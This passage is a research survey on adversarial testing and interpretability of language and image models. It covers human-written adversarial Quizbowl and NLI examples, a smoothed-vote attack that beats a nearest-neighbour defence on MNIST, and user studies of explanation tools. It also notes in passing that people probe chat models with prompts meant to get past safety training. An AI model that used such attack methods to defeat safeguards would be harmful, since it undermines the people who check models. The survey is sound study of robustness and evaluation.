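People can make changes that no synonym list contains, and they usually know whether a text still makes sense. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) built an interface for people who write questions for Quizbowl, a trivia competition. Each question is a series of clues ordered from hard to easy, and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Automatic methods work poorly on texts this long. A network that rewrites sentences in a different grammatical form produced valid paraphrases of Quizbowl questions only 3% of the time.

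As the author types, the interface shows the model's five best guesses, the point in the question where it first answers correctly, and a highlighted copy of the text. The highlights come from gradients for the neural model and mark the matching words for the other system, a search engine over older questions and Wikipedia.

One author chose Johannes Brahms as the answer and began with a clue that named Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The system identified Brahms almost at once, and the author saw that Pohl's name appears on the composer's Wikipedia page. The author replaced the name with Pohl's job, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and the system guessed Chopin. A later clue mentioned "Variations on a Theme by Haydn", which again let the system identify Brahms, so the author wrote the title in German.

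In total, 115 authors wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the search engine and 406 against the neural model. To check that the questions were fair, Wallace and colleagues mixed 60 of them with 60 from a national school championship and read them to experienced players. The players answered 89.7% of the new questions correctly and 84.2% of the ordinary ones, a difference that could be due to chance. They also answered the new questions earlier.

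The models did much worse on these questions. A third model, which the question writers had never seen, got 54.1% of ordinary questions right and 32.4% of those written against the search engine. In a live match on such questions, a team of strong human players beat the best Quizbowl system of the time by 300 points to 30. The same system had beaten a comparable team 475 to 200 on ordinary questions.

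Questions that fooled the search engine also fooled the neural models, but the search engine had little trouble with questions written against the neural model. This is probably because question writers beat the search engine by removing names and other telltale words, which the neural models also needed. Changes in phrasing alone could also fool the neural model.

Wallace and colleagues sorted a sample of 100 questions by what made them hard. Some belong to more than one group:

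| Source of difficulty | Share of questions |
|---|---|
| Rewording of a familiar clue | 38% |
| A clue the models had never seen | 26% |
| Several steps of reasoning | 25% |
| Combining familiar clues | 15% |
| A hint at the wrong type of answer | 7% |
| Logic or arithmetic | 5% |

The highlights helped in some of the authors' recorded edits and failed in others. In a question about conic sections, one author removed a phrase with the highlighted words "ellipse" and "parabola", and the search engine changed its answer to "sphere". Another author kept rewriting the highlighted parts of a question but couldn't fool the neural model, and gave up. Several authors said in interviews that the interface was most useful for identifying stock clues they hadn't known were common. But the study had no comparison group writing without highlights, so it doesn't show how much the highlights helped beyond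 the guesses alone.

Writers don't need highlights to fool a model. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) gave crowd workers a short passage and a label and asked for a hypothesis with that label that the model would get wrong. After each attempt, workers saw only the model's probability for each label. They had five tries in the first round and ten in later ones. Two other people then checked every hypothesis that fooled the model, and a third settled any disagreement.

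After each round, the researchers trained a new model on the examples collected so far and started again. From the second round on, they used several copies of the model and picked one at random each time, so that workers couldn't exploit the quirks of a single copy.

| Round | Model | Model disagreed with the writer | Error confirmed by other people | Average tries | Average time per confirmed error |
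|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | 29.7% | 18.3% | 3.4 | 199 seconds |
| 2 | RoBERTa | 16.6% | 8.1% | 6.4 | 355 seconds |
| 3 | RoBERTa, with more training data | 17.5% | 8.6% | 6.4 | 284 seconds |

In the second and third rounds, about half of the apparent successes failed the check. People are better than programs that substitute synonyms at keeping a text grammatical, but they often write text whose label is doubtful.

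One confirmed error came from a news story about a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The hypothesis was that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the story, but the model answered "neutral".

The confirmed error rate more than halved after the first round. The second round changed both the model and the training data, so the table doesn't show how much the adversarial examples contributed. The third round added news, fiction and other sources, and its confirmed error rate on Wikipedia passages alone was 6.9%.

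Other tests suggest that training on the examples fixed particular weaknesses more than it improved the model in general. Adding all three rounds to RoBERTa's training data raised its accuracy on a separate test of numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%. Workers in the first two rounds had often used numbers and dates. Accuracy on a test of negation barely changed, from 61.9% to 62.2%. RoBERTa still scored only 44.4% on the test set from the third round, where guessing gives 33%. These scores are for models from 2019 and don't show how well current ones would do.

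Nie and colleagues were less sure how to use their method on models that generate text, because it relies on a correct label that other people can confirm. People also test current chat models with prompts meant to get around their safety training.

### Neighbour agreement as a defence

The layer-by-layer vote in deep k-nearest neighbours was partly a defence against attacks. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that the training data should support a prediction at every layer, and they treat a prediction as suspect when many of the input's neighbours have different labels. Wallace and colleagues reasoned that an attack should be difficult because it would have to change an input's neighbours at every layer.

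Papernot and McDaniel tested the defence against an attacker who knew about it. The attacker picked a training image with a different label and altered the input until the two had similar representations at the first layer, hoping that their representations at later layers would then be similar too. Sitawarin and Wagner point out that this is harder than necessary, because the attacker only has to win the vote, not imitate a particular image.

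The obstacle to a better attack is that votes are all or nothing. A tiny change to an image usually leaves its list of neighbours the same, so the gradient of the vote count is zero and gives no direction to follow. Sitawarin and Wagner replaced the count with a smooth approximation. For an image z, their attack looks for a small change δ that minimises

Σ σ(‖f(xᵢ) − f(z + δ)‖ − η)

where the sum covers every layer and the 75 closest training images xᵢ with a chosen wrong label. The function f gives the representation at a layer, and η is the typical distance from an image to its 75th neighbour there. The function σ is close to 0 for images well inside that distance, which get a vote, and close to 1 for images well outside it. Minimising the sum therefore pulls in as many wrong votes as possible.

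They tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The defended network was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images. When each pixel could change by up to a fifth of its range, the older attack reduced accuracy to 88.9% and the new one to 17.4%.

The original argument failed because the attack did not have to change the neighbours at every layer. In their paper, an altered six still had mostly sixes as neighbours at the first layer, but almost all its neighbours at the last layer were fives, and fives won the overall vote.

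Disagreement among neighbours still gave some warning. Papernot and McDaniel turn it into a credibility score by comparing it with the disagreement for held-out images, and most altered images had a credibility below 0.1. Rejecting every image below that level would have reduced accuracy on ordinary images to 91.2%, which is poor for such an easy task, and 28% of the altered images would still have passed. The attack wasn't designed to raise credibility, and one that was could probably do better. Sitawarin and Wagner nevertheless consider credibility a better warning sign than the network's confidence. *AdvKnn* (2019) describes another attack that uses a smooth approximation of the neighbours.

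Both attacks need details of the model, and Sitawarin and Wagner's also uses the training set. Attacking text would be harder because words can't change by small amounts, although an attacker could try HotFlip with the smoothed vote in place of the loss. Rajani and colleagues got a small improvement on Adversarial NLI by using neighbours, but crowd workers wrote those examples to fool ordinary models, so the result doesn't establish whether a model that uses neighbours would resist an attack designed for it.

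An interactive tool that searched for neighbours only at the last layer, as many do, would have shown the user a list of fives for the altered six, appearing to confirm the wrong answer. Comparing these with the neighbours at an early layer would have revealed the conflict.

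## Whether the tools help people understand a model

An accurate display can still mislead, as the list of fives for the altered six would have done. Faithfulness tests can't detect this problem because they leave out the user, so researchers also study what people do with the displays.

### What the studies measure

| What the user has to do | What the result can miss |
|---|---|
| Predict the model's output | Someone who knows the task can often guess the output without understanding the model |
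| Find a fault that the researchers planted | Real faults may be subtler, and no one asks the user a question that points to them |
| Judge when to trust the model | A user can learn which answers look wrong without learning why the model gives them |
| Carry out an analysis unaided | A user can run many experiments and draw the wrong conclusions |

Simulatability is the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two versions. In forward simulation, the user sees an input and an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the user sees an input, its output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an edited input. Either way, the gain is

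gain = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without them

*Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019) also accounts for speed by measuring the rate at which people reproduce a model's predictions. It uses this to derive a measure of trust that shows when people's decisions follow the model's too closely.

### Guessing GPT-2's next word

Yin and Neubig tested their contrastive maps on ten graduate students in machine learning. Each student read 400 unfinished sentences and chose which of two words GPT-2 had preferred. GPT-2 was right in half the cases, so a student who always picked the correct word would have scored 50%.

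| Salience map shown | All sentences | GPT-2 right | GPT-2 wrong | Students called it useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 74.5% | 48.3% | |
| Gradient times embedding | 64.0% | 78.3% | 49.8% | 62% |
| The same, contrastive | 65.6% | 79.0% | 52.3% | 64% |
| Erasing each word | 63.1% | 79.0% | 47.3% | 47% |
| The same, contrastive | 64.6% | 77.0% | 52.3% | 65% |

The best map raised the students' accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, or about 34 more correct answers in 800. When GPT-2 was wrong, which is when a developer most needs help, the students did about as well as random guessing, whichever map they used.

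The students' preferences were a poor guide to what helped them. They called the contrastive erasure map useful far more often than the ordinary one, but were only 1.5 points more accurate with it. Their opinions of individual maps were more informative. With contrastive erasure, they were right 70.5% of the time when they found the map useful and 53.7% when they didn't, though the gap may partly be because some sentences were easier than others.

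### ALMANACS: a language model in place of the user

Studies like this are slow, so *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023) introduces a benchmark that uses GPT-4 instead of people to predict a model's answers. The model answers yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions and power seeking. The questions have no objectively right answer, so GPT-4 can't do well just by answering them correctly. Each question comes from a template with five blanks, and the test questions include phrases that never appear in the training questions.

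For each test question, GPT-4 reads the ten most similar training questions, the model's probability of answering "yes" to each, and an explanation of each answer. It never sees an explanation for the test question, which might give the answer away. If the model's probability of "yes" is y and GPT-4 predicts ŷ, the error is

error = y ln(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) ln[(1 − y)/(1 − ŷ)]

A perfect prediction scores 0, and predicting 0.7 when the truth is 0.9 scores about 0.12. The average errors were:

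| Explanation added to the ten examples | Flan-Alpaca, 3 billion parameters | Vicuna, 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| A similar question with a different answer | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| The model's own written reasons | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| The words with the most attention | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| The top words by integrated gradients | 0.10 | 0.09 |

No method reliably did better than giving no explanation. The largest success that Mills and colleagues point to came from giving a similar question with a different answer, which cut the error for Flan-Alpaca on sycophancy questions from 0.19 to 0.15. But with so many combinations of topic, model and method, a few would look good by chance.

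The condition without explanations already includes ten retrieved neighbours, so the benchmark measures what explanations add to similar examples. Those examples may well have helped, since always predicting the model's average answer gave errors of 0.15 and 0.17, much larger than GPT-4's errors with the ten examples. However, GPT-4 was never tested without examples, so part of the difference may come from its ability to predict a model's answers without them.

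Good explanations can improve GPT-4's predictions. Mills and colleagues built a simple artificial model and told GPT-4 roughly which phrases pushed it towards "yes", which cut GPT-4's error from 0.54 to 0.30. Giving GPT-4 the exact weights cut the error to 0.16. Ten people also spent 40 hours each making the same kind of predictions on five of the topics. Again, no method was clearly better overall than giving no explanation. On hiring decisions, though, written reasons and lists of important words helped the people but not GPT-4.

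### Repeating the test with newer models

Researchers still use models as stand-ins for people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model to predict another's outputs, because earlier work found that scores on this task correlate with human ratings of usefulness. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, give reasons to doubt these scores. They showed four language models explanations of text classifiers, including LIME maps and written reasons. The explanations helped Qwen-3.5-9B, Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 a little but hindered Llama-3.1-8B.

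The stand-ins seem to have mostly done the classification task themselves. The classifier was wrong on half the test texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5. With only a task description and the label names, the stand-ins scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes without seeing any of its predictions. Adding explanations rarely changed their answers. For a classifier of biographies, one method associated "dentist" with words like "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another gave "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against that label. Both methods scored 0.712 on that group of occupations.

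Replacing the label names with "Class_0" and "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but creates another. The highest-scoring explanation then only gave the meaning of a label, for example that Class_0 meant "surgeon", and did not describe how the classifier works.

*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports more encouraging results for explanations that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 wrote about their own answers. People and language-model judges saw a model's answer to a question like "Do all birds fly?" and predicted its answer to "Do some birds fly?". The explanations made both groups more accurate, with an average gain of about 30 percentage points for a weaker language-model judge and 15 for a stronger one. Some of the gain may come from a greater willingness to guess. On one type of yes/no question, the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations,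 below the 50% expected from random guessing, so the scoring apparently counts a refusal to guess as an error.

### Trusting a display without understanding it

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), which introduced LIME, tested whether people could choose the better of two text classifiers. One relied on words that don't generalise and was 57.3% accurate on new data, while the other was 69.0% accurate. Participants chose the better classifier more often with LIME than with a simpler explanation method, and much more often when a program picked varied examples than when the examples were random. But they knew one classifier was worse, which makes the task easier than noticing an unexpected fault.

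In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) set a task closer to ordinary work. They gave 11 data scientists a table of census data, a model that predicted income, and one of two tools that chart how each column affects the predictions. They also built in six common problems. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age.

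On average, the participants noticed 2.5 of the six, even though any sign of confusion or suspicion counted and the questions pointed to the affected columns. They still rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the jump at 38 and remarked, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. At most 5.6% could accurately describe what the score on any of the charts meant, and about half didn't understand it at all. For 97 of them, the researchers rearranged the column names so that the least important columns appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than the others, but were no more likely to voice suspicions and rated it just as ready for use.

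Every group in the study used a tool, so it can't show that the tools made people worse at finding faults. It does show that people can misread a chart and still feel sure of their reading. The study used tables, but *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) cites a similar result for text, in which highlighting words increased people's trust in predictions even when the highlighting was random. The paper also describes users who lost trust in a system when explanations revealed that it only weighed individual words and ignored the wider context, although this simple method was accurate. A change in trust is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much trust the model deserves.

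### Whether similar examples help

Most experiments that show people neighbours use images. In *Won't you see my neighbor?* (2022), Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues asked people to predict whether a classifier would label an image correctly. Seeing the image's nearest neighbours improved their predictions, but it also seemed to influence how they labelled the image themselves. *Play MNIST For Me!* (2020) found, in an experiment with 165 people, that similar examples made a digit classifier's mistakes look slightly more correct.

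These results fit together, because neighbours that help a user predict a wrong answer can also make that answer look right.

Choosing neighbours differently may reduce this problem. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared ordinary nearest neighbours with ones chosen partly by their features. People rated wrong predictions 2.83 for correctness with the ordinary neighbours and 2.49 with the feature-guided ones, while correct predictions scored about 4.3 with both. *CoProNN* (2024) reports that people accepted 23.5% of a model's wrong suggestions when they saw neighbours based on concepts, compared with 29.3% without them. Each person saw only two wrong suggestions, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance.

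*Advancing Post Hoc Case Based Explanation with Feature Highlighting* (2023) cites evidence that users strongly prefer examples to other explanations. In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (2022), which concerns a model that compares sentences, one participant wrote that keywords hadn't helped but a similar pair of sentences had. Another followed the examples against their own intuition, which is sensible when the task is to predict the model's output but risky when it is to check whether the model is right.

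### What people learned from PatchLens and ELIA

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular website that teaches how a language model is built and runs GPT-2 in the browser. They randomly assigned 61 people without formal AI training to one of the two for a session of about an hour:

| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote at least one prompt from scratch | 21 of 32 | 1 of 29 |
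| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |
| Average score on 13 multiple-choice questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Average rating of own understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |

The difference in test scores could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.78 questions in Transformer Explainer's favour to 0.34 in PatchLens's. PatchLens users scored lower on average but rated their own understanding slightly higher than Transformer Explainer users did. The test covered general facts that either tool could teach, such as that a model writes one token at a time, so it didn't measure whether people could interpret a patching experiment. A quarter of the difference in scores comes from one question that used the word "weights", which the PatchLens lessons avoid.

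The difference in prompts is much clearer, but it measures activity rather than understanding, and the design of the tools encouraged it. PatchLens shows nothing until the user runs a prompt, and its lessons suggest writing one, while Transformer Explainer opens with an example already loaded. Many PatchLens users adapted prompts from the lessons. After a lesson showing that the model has access only to what is in the prompt, one user typed "What is my mother's name again? I told you yesterday". That is a reasonable experiment, but the study didn't assess what users concluded from such tests.

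An earlier workshop came closer to testing independent analysis. Thirteen philosophy graduate students used the logit lens through a programming notebook, and nine of the ten who finished found something potentially interesting. One of them was still "not sure how I could use this to draw firm conclusions".

Eidt and Feldhus studied 18 computer science undergraduates, who all used all three ELIA pages, through ratings, a quiz and interviews. The students found the three-dimensional plot of task types very clear (median rating 5 out of 5) and the word heatmap confusing (3 out of 5 for ease of use). The study did not compare interactive and static versions of the same display, but Eidt and Feldhus interpret these results as a preference for interactive displays over static ones. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe the heatmap as interactive. The main circuit graph, which is also interactive,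 overwhelmed users.

The quiz provides little evidence about learning. Novices averaged 95%, intermediate users 98% and experts 100%, so the questions may have been too easy. Eidt and Feldhus argue that ELIA's written explanations narrowed the gap between novices and experts, citing the lack of a significant correlation between experience and scores. But with 18 people, the observed correlation of 0.30 is compatible with anything from a slightly negative to a strong positive relationship. The study also had no group without the explanations, and students often relied on the person running the session for context.

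### Training, the task and the chance to test a guess

Poor results may reflect a lack of training. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model to use. But such experience takes years, and everyone in the survey already had access to a tutorial. Lincroft and colleagues cite conflicting evidence on short courses. Clerc and colleagues found that a two-hour workshop made students better at judging a model's responses. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson on how models work didn't stop people from accepting wrong recommendations from ChatGPT, and led them to ignore more of the correct ones.

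The benefit also depends on the task. Poché and colleagues saw the clearest gains on emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the stand-ins did worse without help. A study that uses easy texts may therefore miss a real benefit.

Another reply is that explanations are more useful when people can act on them. Kaur and colleagues recommend tools that let users follow up on what they see. Their survey participants couldn't do this because they saw only fixed charts. A LIT user who suspects that a word is affecting a prediction can delete it and see whether the prediction changes.

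The closest test of this idea had discouraging results. Lincroft and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues that compared interactive lessons with static versions of the same material. In the lesson on language models, people could change the words around a gap and see how the model's predictions for the missing word changed. Interactive lessons improved understanding of the other three topics, but scores on language models fell in every group, including one that had no lesson. Lincroft and colleagues suspect the problem was how the lesson presented the model. A more direct test would give two groups the same salience maps and a model with a planted fault, but let only one group edit the texts.
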